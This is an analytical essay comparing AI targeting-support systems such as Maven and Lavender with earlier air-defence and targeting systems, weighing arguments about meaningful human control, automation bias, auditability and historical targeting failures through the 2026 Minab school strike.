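The comparison also sorts systems by function, not age, and Blanchard and Bruun state that decision support is not new. American forces in Vietnam used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes that effort as mildly successful at best and easy to fool. By the end of the Cold War, NATO could survey a battlefield and represent it digitally. Breadth therefore separates Maven from Aegis much more clearly than from older targeting computers. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* likewise finds the underlying principles familiar and expresses more concern about how far the tools have spread.

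Even a single older system can both execute decisions and inform them. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a Patriot battery switches between the two whenever its crew changes the engagement mode.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

Lavender, an Israeli system for nominating people as targets, is a good example of how a learned system might differ from older ones. Wood and colleagues, relying mainly on reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, write that it combines phone-call patterns, message metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack.

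An officer who thinks Calfee's simulated cruiser gives too many points for a missing IFF reply can object. When a system learns to score people, by contrast, developers choose the data, but training determines how much each item counts. Moving house three times could outweigh an ordinary phone record without anyone having decided that it should. Many civilians in a city under bombardment move often, and a model trained on examples that don't reflect this could rate people as more suspicious because they fled.

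The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* gives the example of a vehicle that moves in an "anomalous" way. The vehicle departs from whatever pattern the data contain, but no officer has written down what a normal journey looks like. The article warns that relying on such patterns may produce more targets without making targeting more accurate.

One reply is that people still set the standard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study comparing trust in algorithms at the U.S. Military Academy and among the general public, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. Setting a confidence level is a decision someone can answer for. But a commander who lowers the cutoff from 90 to 80 is deciding how many people go on the list, without giving a reason for including any particular person.

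Another reply is that AI is the latest step in a long development. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces a line from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, through laser-guided and GPS-guided bombs, to computer vision that lets an operator define a set of targets and an area in which to attack them. Users of the older Israeli Harpy also specified a class of target and an area. Computer vision changes how the machine decides that an object belongs to the class. Harpy looks for radar emissions, while a vision model relies on patterns it has learned from images.

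The change from written to learned criteria also extends to weapons. Wood and colleagues describe a South Korean anti-tank missile, Cheongeom, that can lock on to a target in an emergency using a model trained on more than 800,000 frames. So the distinction between written and learned criteria doesn't match the distinction between decision support and weapons.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that the change in kind comes later, with agents built on large language models. Such an agent plans a series of steps, uses other software to carry them out, checks the results and tries again if necessary. With earlier systems, including most that use machine learning, someone had to anticipate what the system should look for, such as an object crossing a perimeter. In the middle of an operation, a commander could tell an agent that there may be a hostage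 in one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent would decide which sensors to consult, how to reconcile conflicting reports, how much evidence is enough and when to ask a person.

Davidovic argues that this moves initiative and interpretation from people to software. Neither the commander's intent nor the developer's would then adequately explain why a force struck one target and not another. Relying on software differs from giving staff orders in plain language and leaving the method to them, as commanders have always done, because a commander can question a staff officer, who is also responsible for the work.

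Davidovic's 2022 argument against requiring a human in the loop is compatible with the new conclusion, which is conditional. If ethical use requires human judgement in the process, these agents don't leave enough of it. The argument is also partly about the future. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, battle-management software from the company Anduril, and there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. However, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

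### Which options reach the commander

Careful review of a target list can't correct for omissions from it. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which an officer sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the officer never sees the alternatives.

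Suppose software examines 400 objects and passes 40 to the staff. If the staff check all 40 thoroughly, they may catch every wrong entry. But they cannot notice a mistake among the other 360, which they never see, and training them to be more sceptical of the 40 would not change that. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to require that systems show competing explanations, alternative targets and uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

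Talbert saw something similar in a training exercise. An AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras when the person it was supposed to track left by a side exit with their head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The software moved that camera's feed down the list and promoted better matches from elsewhere. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk, but only after data from another sensor suggested that the person was gone. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not proof. It shows that recovering from such a miss depends on someone having a reason to look outside the list and on the discarded material still being available.

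The missing option may also be a different course of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They imagine a target that is about to move. An analyst asks for new strike options using only forces already in the area, and the system offers one with a larger blast radius and an updated estimate of civilian harm. The officers weigh that harm against the risk of the target escaping. They have useful information and can refuse the strike. But the system's options are all strikes, so the officers won't consider following the target until it is away from any houses unless someone thinks of it.

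Some information that matters to a targeting decision may never be in the data. Summers imagines an enemy commander whom it would be lawful to kill, but who is in secret talks about a ceasefire. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser asks whether the force could strike and a policy adviser asks whether it should. Software without data on the talks might put this commander at the top of a target list. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), which is about civilian uses, similarly argues that AI systems help define what a decision is about, for instance by turning need into a predicted cost.

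Older systems also shape what operators see. For example, the drop-track doctrine on Aegis clears tracks from the screen. Human staffs discard options too, and a general who receives three plans seldom hears about the ones a major rejected. Talbert agrees that the failure is old and institutional. But in Talbert's account of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, people had access to the evidence against the software's classification and gave it too little weight. Those cases are evidence about automation bias, but they provide little evidence about options that people never see.

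AI may make the old problem worse by giving many staffs the same filter. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on shared models reduces the variety of thinking that helps people notice what the models miss. A blind spot in one of Maven's models could recur in every American combatant command, whereas separate staffs would probably make different mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also make the stronger claim that AI reconstitutes command judgement instead of augmenting it. Talbert's exercise supports a milder claim, since the analyst's own judgement worked well once there was a reason to use it.

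Software can also add to what reviewers see. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application with an optional AI tool that searches reports and other unstructured data for signs of civilians near a target. Staff could hardly search that much material by hand in the time available. Such a tool might find a document that stops a strike, but if it finds nothing, staff could become too confident that no civilians are there.

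### What an inquiry can reconstruct

After an American strike in Kabul in 2021 turned out to be a mistake, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Summers uses the case to show how armed forces learn from errors. He argues that an inquiry can't reconstruct the reasoning in this way if software nominates a target through steps nobody can trace. Blanchard and Bruun add that the difficulty may begin early in the targeting cycle, long before anyone orders an attack.

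How much an inquiry would lose depends on the software. With an image detector, investigators could recover the picture, the model version, its confidence estimate and the name of the officer who approved the strike. They could also rerun the model and alter the picture to see what changes the answer. But they would still lack the stated reason an analyst can give, such as having mistaken a water tank for a fuel tank.

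Language-model agents would be harder to investigate. Davidovic notes that an agent with a memory of past operations could respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. To reproduce its decision, investigators would need a record of what was in its memory at the time.

The Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Hehir (2026) in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Opaque reasoning can't explain that answer, because a simple log would show whether staff had used a program. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose such logs, along with readable records of how a system reached its output. They also want the Pentagon to require that these records be faithful to the system's actual process. An inquiry that relied on a plausible but false explanation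 could correct the wrong thing.

Human reasoning isn't fully open to inspection either, and analysts misremember or protect themselves. Summers treats the ability to audit a system as a design requirement and suggests using other AI to challenge the system's recommendations before a strike. He does not conclude that armed forces should keep AI out of targeting.

### Whether criticism and reassurance carry over

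Wood and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people should name the system they are criticising, because its problems depend on how it works and what it is for. Facial recognition may be less accurate for some ethnic groups, while a program that transcribes intercepted Russian speech may misunderstand a local expression. A tool that searches the Pentagon's own policy documents raises few concerns if staff use it only for that. They expect concerns about weapons with limited autonomy to be mostly about reliability. With software that nominates targets, they also worry that people will hand over to it a decision about who may die.

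They draw their conclusion about criticism, but one can infer from their reasoning, though they don't claim it, that reassurance has the same limits. If an objection to Lavender doesn't automatically apply to Cheongeom because the two work differently, then the good record of a ship's gun doesn't automatically count in favour of Lavender. The continuity view relies on this kind of transfer when it generalises from Phalanx to "military AI".

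The inference also limits what critics can claim. Lavender scores people by their behaviour, while Maven's vision models find objects in pictures, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. Summers often writes about "AI" as if it were a single thing, and his argument is much weaker against a narrow tool that only looks for signs of civilians. Some lessons carry over where the cause is the same. Wood and colleagues note that an intelligence program and one that nominates targets can make the same error, but the second program's error has worse consequences because of what people do with the output.

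### Differences of kind and of degree

A difference in kind, for this purpose, is one that more speed, range or computing power could not have produced in a 1980s rule-based system. Criteria learned from data meet this definition, because even if engineers had given Aegis a thousand more rules, someone could still have read them. The difficulty of reconstructing a model's reasons results from the same change, so it shouldn't count as a second difference in kind. Missing logs don't count either, because they are an administrative failure that could occur with any system.

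Breadth of use is a difference of degree, since armed forces had computers that informed targeting and computers that fired weapons before machine learning. The influence on a commander's options also differs in degree, though potentially by a lot. Rules and human staffs have always filtered those options, but software can discard far more, and it is harder to find out what a learned ranking tends to discard. Agents of the sort Davidovic describes would be a further difference of kind, because they would set their own intermediate goals.

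These differences don't always occur together. A hand-written program that ranked buildings for attack could leave options out of what a commander sees, just as Maven might, but an inquiry could still read its rules. Cheongeom uses learned criteria but has no list of options to narrow. Anyone who argues that AI targeting support is new therefore has to specify which feature makes it new and show that the particular system has that feature.

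## The view that air defence set a harmful standard of human control

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) accept Horowitz's history but reject his conclusion. They agree that armed forces gave machines a large part in the use of force decades ago and that this set a precedent, but they think it was a bad one. Ingvild Bode is a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts was then a lecturer at the University of Hertfordshire. They published the study with the campaign group Drone Wars UK.

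Bode and Watts also disagree with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which shares most of their aims and wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to keep meaningful human control because they work within tight parameters, shoot at munitions instead of people, and let a human override them. Bode and Watts answer that the override often gives the human very little control. If diplomats model a future rule on existing practice, it may require almost nothing of the human operator.

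### Two senses of "meaningless"

The study's title has two senses. In the first, human control is meaningless at the moment of decision, because the system is too fast, the task too complex and the demands on the operator too great for any real deliberation. In the second, human control has shrunk over time as armed forces passed one task after another to the machine. Either can be true without the other. A crew might have had no real control from the day a system entered service, or it might have lost much of its control over the years and still have enough to stop a mistaken shot.

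Bode and Watts describe degrees of human control with a five-level scale borrowed from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, which has the most control, people deliberate about a specific target before they attack. At the second, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, the program selects the target and a person has to approve it. At the fourth, the program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it. At the fifth, the program attacks without human involvement.

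If the operator does nothing, a system that needs approval holds its fire, while one that allows a veto shoots. Bode and Watts argue that this difference can disappear in practice at machine speed. An operator who has a few seconds, and nothing to go on except the software's own label, has little reason to withhold approval, so the approval works like a veto that hardly anyone uses.

They set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system picks its targets, including its known weaknesses, such as the kinds of track it tends to misclassify. Operators must also understand the situation they are in. Finally, they must be able to scrutinise the system's choice instead of over-trusting it, which requires information from a source other than the system. Operators should also be able to abort an attack, but on this view that ability is of little use if they cannot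 tell when to use it.

Bode and Watts want international law to treat these conditions as a hard limit on weapons development. They accept that restricting what a weapon may shoot at and where also helps, but they don't think such restrictions can make up for an operator who understands too little. This conflicts with the usual defence of Phalanx, which is based on the narrow limits within which the system operates.

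### Twenty-eight systems and five aircraft

The evidence has two parts. The first is a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons like Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, and six defend against ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts chose the systems to cover the leading developers and the period since the 1970s. They included Phalanx and Iron Dome partly because others considered those two unproblematic.

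Each entry describes the system's upgrades and automated functions. Where data exist, it also gives how quickly the system can fire after detecting a target and how many targets it can handle at once, as proxies for the human role. Five of the close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly need about six seconds to fire. The Russian S-400, which has a much longer range, reportedly needs nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

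These figures describe what a machine can do in automatic mode, which may be very different from how crews usually use it. The rules of engagement for that use are often unclear to outsiders. The sources are press reports, ministries' fact sheets, think-tank studies and manufacturers' publicity. Bode and Watts admit all this and call the entries indicative. They also quote a remark from a House of Lords inquiry that defence companies emphasise their products' autonomy in marketing and downplay it at the United Nations. Because the catalogue relies partly on marketing, it may overstate how automated the systems are.

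The catalogue gives uneven support to the historical claim that human control eroded gradually. Gunners in the Second World War still followed enemy aircraft by hand, even when the gunsight corrected for the target's movement. Then aircraft and missiles became much faster. After Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, navies wanted guns that could react at once. Phalanx could do the whole job by itself when it entered service around 1980, so its crews had little control to lose. The claim fits Patriot better, because the Army later added the ability to intercept ballistic missiles, which needed more automation than shooting at aircraft.

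One upgrade in the catalogue, however, seems to have restored some of the understanding that earlier technology had taken from operators. The manufacturer of the French Crotale added an infrared camera so that operators could see whether an object was a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which they could not tell from a radar symbol.

Bode and Watts studied four systems whose crews had shot down the wrong aircraft: Aegis (Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988), Patriot (the two allied jets in 2003), and the Russian-made Buk (Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014) and Tor (Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020).

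### How a reduced role comes to seem appropriate

Bode and Watts describe a process that starts with reasonable decisions. Threats get faster, so engineers automate a task that people can no longer do fast enough. A few years later they automate another. An operator who used to search for aircraft and classify them now watches a screen where software has already done both.

Most of the time the operator has very little left to do. But on the rare occasion when the software is wrong, the operator has to notice within seconds, without having done any of the work that might have revealed the mistake. Bode and Watts call this role both minimal and "impossibly complex". They think better training helps but can't make the job doable in every case.

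The practice then spreads through sales. At least 89 states operate air-defence systems, and by 2017 the makers of Phalanx had produced more than 850 for over 20 countries. A navy that buys Phalanx also gets the division of tasks between operator and machine that its designers chose, and after some decades that division seems normal. In 2014 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that a human had to authorise every release of weapons, even with Phalanx, but did not discuss what that person could know or judge in the time available.

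According to Bode and Watts, the result is a norm, by which they mean an understanding within some group of what behaviour is appropriate. It need not be universal or stated. Bode had developed the theory earlier with Hendrik Huelss. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), they criticised scholars for paying too much attention to norms that people debate in public, and too little to the procedural standards that emerge while people develop and use a weapon.

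Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, distinguish deliberative practices, such as treaty talks, from non-deliberative ones, which soldiers and engineers carry out without stating any principle. They compare air defence to drones. Targeted killing came to seem acceptable to some states once they had armed drones, although it departed from earlier understandings of when force was allowed. The comparison is only partly apt, because governments publicly defended some of those killings with new interpretations of what counts as an imminent threat, whereas the standard set by air defence is supposed to have emerged without anyone stating it.

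An American law is probably a better example. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile-defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has ever defined the phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, wrote that a "warm body" at the control station was more or less enough to satisfy it. The people who built and ran the system therefore settled how much judgement the decision had to involve.

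### MH17 and PS752

A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The missile came from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. A Buk battery normally consists of a radar vehicle, a command vehicle and one or more launchers, but this launcher was apparently operating alone in a field. Steve Zaloga, an expert on Russian weapons, said that a Buk crew lacks the information air traffic controllers have and knows only that something is flying at 33,000 feet. Ukraine had lost more than ten military aircraft over the region in the previous four weeks, and some experts think the crew mistook the airliner for another military transport.

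Bode and Watts acknowledge that nobody knows how much control the crew had. They consider it possible that the launcher was in an automatic or semi-automatic mode, which would have made the crew's inexperience more dangerous. But their most specific evidence of automation concerns the seconds after launch, when the crew had already made the mistake. The crew clearly lacked situational understanding, but it is much less clear that automation was the cause, since a crew aiming by hand with the same radar picture could have made the same error.

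Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. The two missiles came from a Tor-M1, a short-range air-defence battery. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to a commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the air-defence network had warned the crew several times that cruise missiles were coming, and the operator mistook the airliner for one. The operator asked for authorisation but could not get through, because of jamming or heavy network traffic, and had about ten seconds to decide.

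It is again uncertain which mode the system was in. Bode and Watts follow the air-power analyst Justin Bronk in thinking that the cruise-missile story suggests the system was in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused the two. This inference is shaky, because they also cite a description of the Tor's automatic mode in which the system targets everything it fails to recognise as friendly, and that could easily include an airliner.

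If a person did identify the aircraft and choose to fire, the case looks like ordinary human error, which is what Iran called it. Bode and Watts object that this label leaves the lowest-ranking people to answer for how others designed and ran the system, and distracts from how the technology structured the choice. The ten seconds did structure the choice, but they came from a short-range radar on a vehicle that had no wider picture of Iranian air traffic, and the crew would have had the same ten seconds if they had done everything by hand. Both airliner cases are strong evidence for requiring situational understanding. They are much weaker evidence that automation eroded human control than the Patriot cases, where the software supplied the wrong classification.

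### From weapons to advice

Bode later applied the argument more widely. *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) objects that people discuss autonomous weapons as a problem of the future, although the technology is already in use and has shaped how states think about human control. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) extends the argument to software that only gives advice, in a review of American, Ukrainian, Russian and Israeli systems.

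The review covers systems that find statistical patterns in data and explicitly excludes older rule-based automation, so it does not claim that Maven works like Patriot. It cites the air-defence study for the point that putting a human in or on the loop does not guarantee that the human's involvement is any good. On Sharkey's scale, an officer who chooses from Maven's ranked options is on the second-highest level, well above a Patriot operator with a veto. Nadibaidze and colleagues agree that decision support typically involves people more than autonomous weapons do, but they doubt that this is enough. They also object to the word "support", because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement. Nadibaidze (2024) raises the same doubt in the title *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*.

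The examples given for this view are mostly about speed. An American targeting expert told Bloomberg of signing off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it, or one every two minutes. The expert described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Israeli personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to make sure that the target was male. The Israeli military says that its analysts always identify the targets themselves and that the software only helps them cross-check intelligence.

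These reports make rubber-stamping plausible, but they come from a few individuals and don't show how often a reviewer accepted a wrong target. Wood and colleagues' warning about transferring criticism from one setting to another also applies here, because the reports are little evidence about staff who have a day and many sources to check a target.

Nadibaidze and colleagues also explain failure somewhat differently from the 2021 study, in which speed and complexity were the main causes of the air-defence failures. They argue that a system's effects depend heavily on the rules of engagement, targeting doctrine and how many civilian deaths commanders will accept. They attribute the destruction in Gaza to the way people and software worked together under such policies, not to the software's technical features. This makes the criticism of hurried review of target lists more serious in one respect,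 because a headquarters, unlike a ship's crew, can usually choose to work more slowly.

The 2024 review also proposes looser remedies than the 2021 study, which recommended firm limits in international law. The review still includes binding rules as an option, but it describes a general limit on the speed of targeting as potentially unrealistic and recommends limits in particular settings, especially cities. It also recommends that operators compare the software's output with other sources and that militaries keep testing how well people and software work together. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode adds that much depends on design choices, because there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in use.

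### Cases that failed, and cases that did not

The most obvious weakness of the 2021 study is that Bode and Watts chose their five aircraft because something had gone wrong. The study leaves out the airliners that crews identified correctly and left alone, so it can't show how often supervision fails. The catalogue can't show this either. It includes machines that never had an accident, but it contains almost nothing about how their operators behave.

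Bode and Watts explain that detailed information about operators is generally available only for prominent incidents. They also consider their cases representative of similar ones, and name Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 and Korean Air Lines Flight 007. These examples add little support, since they were also failures, and a Soviet fighter pilot shot down the Korean airliner. A better reply is that the case studies are about how supervision fails. A few well-documented disasters can be enough for that purpose, because they show that a crew can formally hold the final decision and still be unable to make it sensibly. They support the careful version of the thesis, that control has become meaningless "in some situations", but not the study's stronger claim that these problems are characteristic of how crews operate modern air defences.

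A count of successful engagements would reveal little about human control. If software is right 99 times out of 100, an operator who approves everything will also be right 99 times, and will look just like an operator who checks carefully except in the hundredth case. More useful evidence would be how often operators catch the software's mistakes, but caught mistakes rarely make the news. Bode and Huelss mention one from a related field, in which Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, rightly disbelieved a warning system that reported a nuclear attack. His control was clearly meaningful. Exercises might provide more such cases, since the people running them know which tracks are really hostile.

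### Threats that leave no time

If the three conditions apply to every shot, Phalanx in automatic mode cannot meet them, because its crew has no time to deliberate. Bode and Watts want navies to pause further automation while people debate it, not to scrap their existing guns. They suspect that the demand for speed is partly self-fulfilling, because each side automates in response to the other's faster weapons. That may be true of arms races, but it does not help a crew defend against an incoming missile.

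Bode and Watts could answer, as many defenders of Phalanx do, that the crew exercises its judgement earlier, when it decides to switch on the automatic mode. But they can't easily say this, because they hold that control at the point of use is decisive. They would do better to concede that it can be right to shoot down a missile with no human judgement, and to object only when governments describe this as human control. An open exemption for missiles would not lead anyone to think that a few seconds to veto an attack is enough when the target is a crewed aircraft or a building. It would also weaken their argument very little, because it would not cover any of the five aircraft, including MH17, which was cruising at 33,000 feet and posed no threat to the crew that shot it down.

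### Whether a shared practice is a shared norm

Dozens of states might operate similar weapons because they face similar missiles and buy from the same few suppliers. The United States and Russia alone developed 12 of the 28 systems in the catalogue. Buying a gun doesn't commit a government to any view about the proper role of its operator. Bode and Huelss concede that such practices may not count as customary international law, which requires states to act widely and uniformly and to believe that a rule applies. They claim only that practice changes what people regard as appropriate, but common behaviour is weak evidence of what people think.

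Official reactions to failures can be read as evidence for or against this view. Bode and Watts note that officials tend to blame human error, and conclude that officials would rather fault a person than question the automation. But a government that blames the operator may well believe that the operator should have been in control, which is the demanding standard that the new norm has supposedly displaced. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army also tightened its rules, requiring crews to get specific authorisation from an Air Force authority before firing. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical because armed forces kept adding automation. That is a fair answer, but if every correction counts as merely tactical, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the norm's existence.

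The best evidence for this view is probably the statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. If even campaigners for a treaty thought that a chance to override Phalanx helped to make human control meaningful, then a modest standard had spread widely. But the campaign gave reasons for accepting the arrangement, and the one about munitions does not extend to crewed aircraft or to people whom software has marked for killing.

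## The view that earlier targeting systems are the closer precedent

Horowitz, Summers and Bode all use air defence as their main comparison, though they draw different lessons from it. In *Kill Chain*, Kevin Baker instead argues that Maven is the latest in a long series of American attempts to shorten the "kill chain", the military's name for the steps between detecting something and destroying it. Most of those attempts, like Maven, concerned trucks, buildings and people on the ground.

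Baker wrote the essay about three weeks into the Iran war, when journalists and members of Congress were asking whether Claude had chosen a school as a target. Baker considers the chatbot a distraction. The essay's argument is about how staff handle records, so it also counts against the comparison with air-defence systems, though Baker isn't writing about Patriot or Aegis. A file on a building, unlike a track on a Patriot screen, can stay the same for years after the building has changed.

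Baker has good evidence for this line of descent. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who signed the memo creating Project Maven in 2017, had been arguing for some years that American forces should make decisions faster than China's and Russia's. When the Army tested Maven in exercises, it used the targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq as its benchmark.

Baker thinks the time these reforms saved had been useful. Meetings, reports and second opinions slowed targeting down, but they also gave people a chance to notice that a category no longer fitted the building. An organisation that runs on rules needs this kind of judgement but can't easily admit it, because its authority depends on appearing to follow the rules. Reformers therefore see only a delay and remove it. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has written admiringly of bees, whose scouts pass on what they have seen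 without weekly reports or meetings. Baker objects that nobody can question a signal passed on this way.

The essay also makes a stronger historical claim, that every attempt to close the gap between seeing a target and destroying it has produced the same failure. Whether this is true depends on the cases.

### Counting trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In the late 1960s the United States ran Operation Igloo White to try to stop supplies from moving through the jungle along the Ho Chi Minh Trail to communist forces in South Vietnam. The operation cost about a billion dollars a year. According to Baker, who draws on Air Force histories, American forces scattered 20,000 sensors along the trail to pick up sounds and ground vibrations. Aircraft overhead relayed the signals to IBM computers at an air base in Thailand. The computers predicted where a convoy would be, and strike aircraft flew to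 those coordinates.

A vibration sensor can't distinguish a truck from an ox cart. The North Vietnamese realized this and played recordings of truck engines, herded animals past the sensors, and hung buckets of urine in trees to set off the chemical detectors.

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign. The CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks it believed North Vietnam had. That comparison isn't conclusive by itself, since North Vietnam could import new trucks and repair damaged ones, which could then be counted again. It is harder to explain why daylight reconnaissance flights failed to find the wrecks. Air Force personnel joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" had consumed them.

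Igloo White is good evidence that a targeting system can look successful for years if its operators measure success by its own output. It is a weaker guide to how Maven finds targets, because Maven's users can look at a picture of what the software has detected, while Igloo White's operators in Thailand couldn't see what had caused a vibration. The two systems are more alike after a strike. When damage reports go straight into the next target list, the count of destroyed targets can rise as impressively as Igloo White's count of trucks did. The CIA's doubts also show that an outside check isn't enough if the people running the campaign can ignore it.

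### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999, General Wesley Clark, the alliance's commander, demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA nominated only one target in the whole war, a Yugoslav government procurement office in Belgrade. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the position from three outdated maps. The building they chose was the Chinese embassy, which had recently moved to a site 440 metres from the procurement office. The strike killed three Chinese journalists.

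The State Department knew about the embassy's move, but the military's database of facilities didn't include it. Several reviews failed to catch the mistake because each relied on the one before. Baker takes this account largely from Jon Lindsay, who served as a Navy intelligence officer in that war and later wrote a book on military information technology. Lindsay calls this circular reporting. The supporting documents piled up and "created the illusion of multiple validations", although they all repeated a single error. On the night of the strike an analyst phoned headquarters with doubts. When asked specifically about collateral damage, the analyst couldn't name a concern, and the strike went ahead.

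The extra reviews gave so little protection because they relied on the same database. Suppose three reviewers each miss one wrong location in ten. If they use separate sources and err independently, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If they all use the same database, they will all miss the same one in ten, and a fourth or fifth reviewer won't help.

The Belgrade case shows that a targeting staff can make this kind of error without machine learning, but it is weaker evidence for Baker's point about speed. Nothing in the case suggests that the CIA's analysts had only minutes, and a slow reviewer who consults the wrong database will still get the wrong answer. Clark's demand made weak targets easier to justify, but a commander can press for more targets with or without software. The case also doesn't show how common such errors were, since NATO struck hundreds of other targets without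 an incident of this kind.

### Leadership strikes and British shifts in Iraq

In 2003 Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders. None killed the intended person. Garlasco left the Pentagon two weeks after the invasion, joined Human Rights Watch, and visited the crater of one of those strikes in Iraq.

Fifty failures in fifty strikes are very unlikely to be bad luck. If the strikes were roughly alike and independent, a method that worked 6 percent of the time would have less than a one in twenty chance of failing all fifty times.

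But Baker draws more from this figure than it supports. The essay describes the process as fast enough to hit fifty buildings but too fast to discover that they were the wrong ones. A strike on a leader can fail because the leader was never in the building or because the leader left before the bomb arrived. More checking would prevent the first failure and more speed would prevent the second, so reformers who wanted faster strikes could also have cited Garlasco's fifty. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), an article the Air Force published during the war, describes how the team estimated the danger to civilians before each strike and chose weapons to reduce it. That precaution could save bystanders, but it did not include checking that the target was there.

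Baker treats a study by John Fyfe, an American officer who had worked in the air operations centre, as the exception to the pattern. The British officers who led some of the centre's shifts had tighter rules of engagement and went back over the risks before approving a strike, while American leaders tended to press ahead. Fyfe thought the British officers had "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic pace. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

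In Baker's view, the delay caught the mistakes. That may be right, but the British shifts differed in their rules and people as well as their pace. Tighter rules may have excluded the riskiest targets before anyone had to deliberate about them. The UK Ministry of Defence (2003) reported that its commanders in the region had delegated authority to attack time-sensitive targets rapidly, so the British were evidently not slow on principle. An outsider's view may have helped more than the extra minutes did. The ministry also reported that Britain had influenced specific American target plans on a number of occasions, and Brian Burridge, the British commander, later described telling an American general how a target might look in London, Berlin or Paris.

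The number of strikes matters too, and Baker doesn't give it. If one strike in fifty normally goes badly wrong, officers who approve only 20 have about a two in three chance of a clean record by luck. A clean record also leaves out the targets that escaped while the officers deliberated.

Even so, Fyfe's comparison is probably the best evidence in the essay, because both groups had the same equipment in the same war. If the difference between them was real, the equipment didn't cause it, and a headquarters that uses Maven could in principle get the same benefit by changing its rules or its staff.

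It is an overstatement to say that every attempt produced the same failure. Igloo White's sensors reported trucks that weren't there, the Belgrade reviewers copied a wrong position from each other, and Garlasco's bombs fell precisely on places where the leaders were not. Baker also chose these cases because they went wrong, as Bode and Watts did with their five aircraft. In all these cases, though, people inside the process had no good way to learn that they were mistaken.

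### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. The provincial governor put the time at 10.45, an hour into the air campaign, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The interval between the impacts is less certain. A munitions consultant told Reuters that the school and the military compound next to it seemed to have been hit almost simultaneously, while Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart.

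The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have. The United States still hasn't publicly accepted responsibility, though the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that some Pentagon staff knew of it within hours. That article, a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, is the fullest account of the strike.

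The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Lawyers for the families told a Tehran court that the school had been open since September 2015 and had 403 pupils, according to the Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. Baker reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency hadn't updated its entry for the building since at least 2013. If these dates are right, the entry may have been accurate when written.

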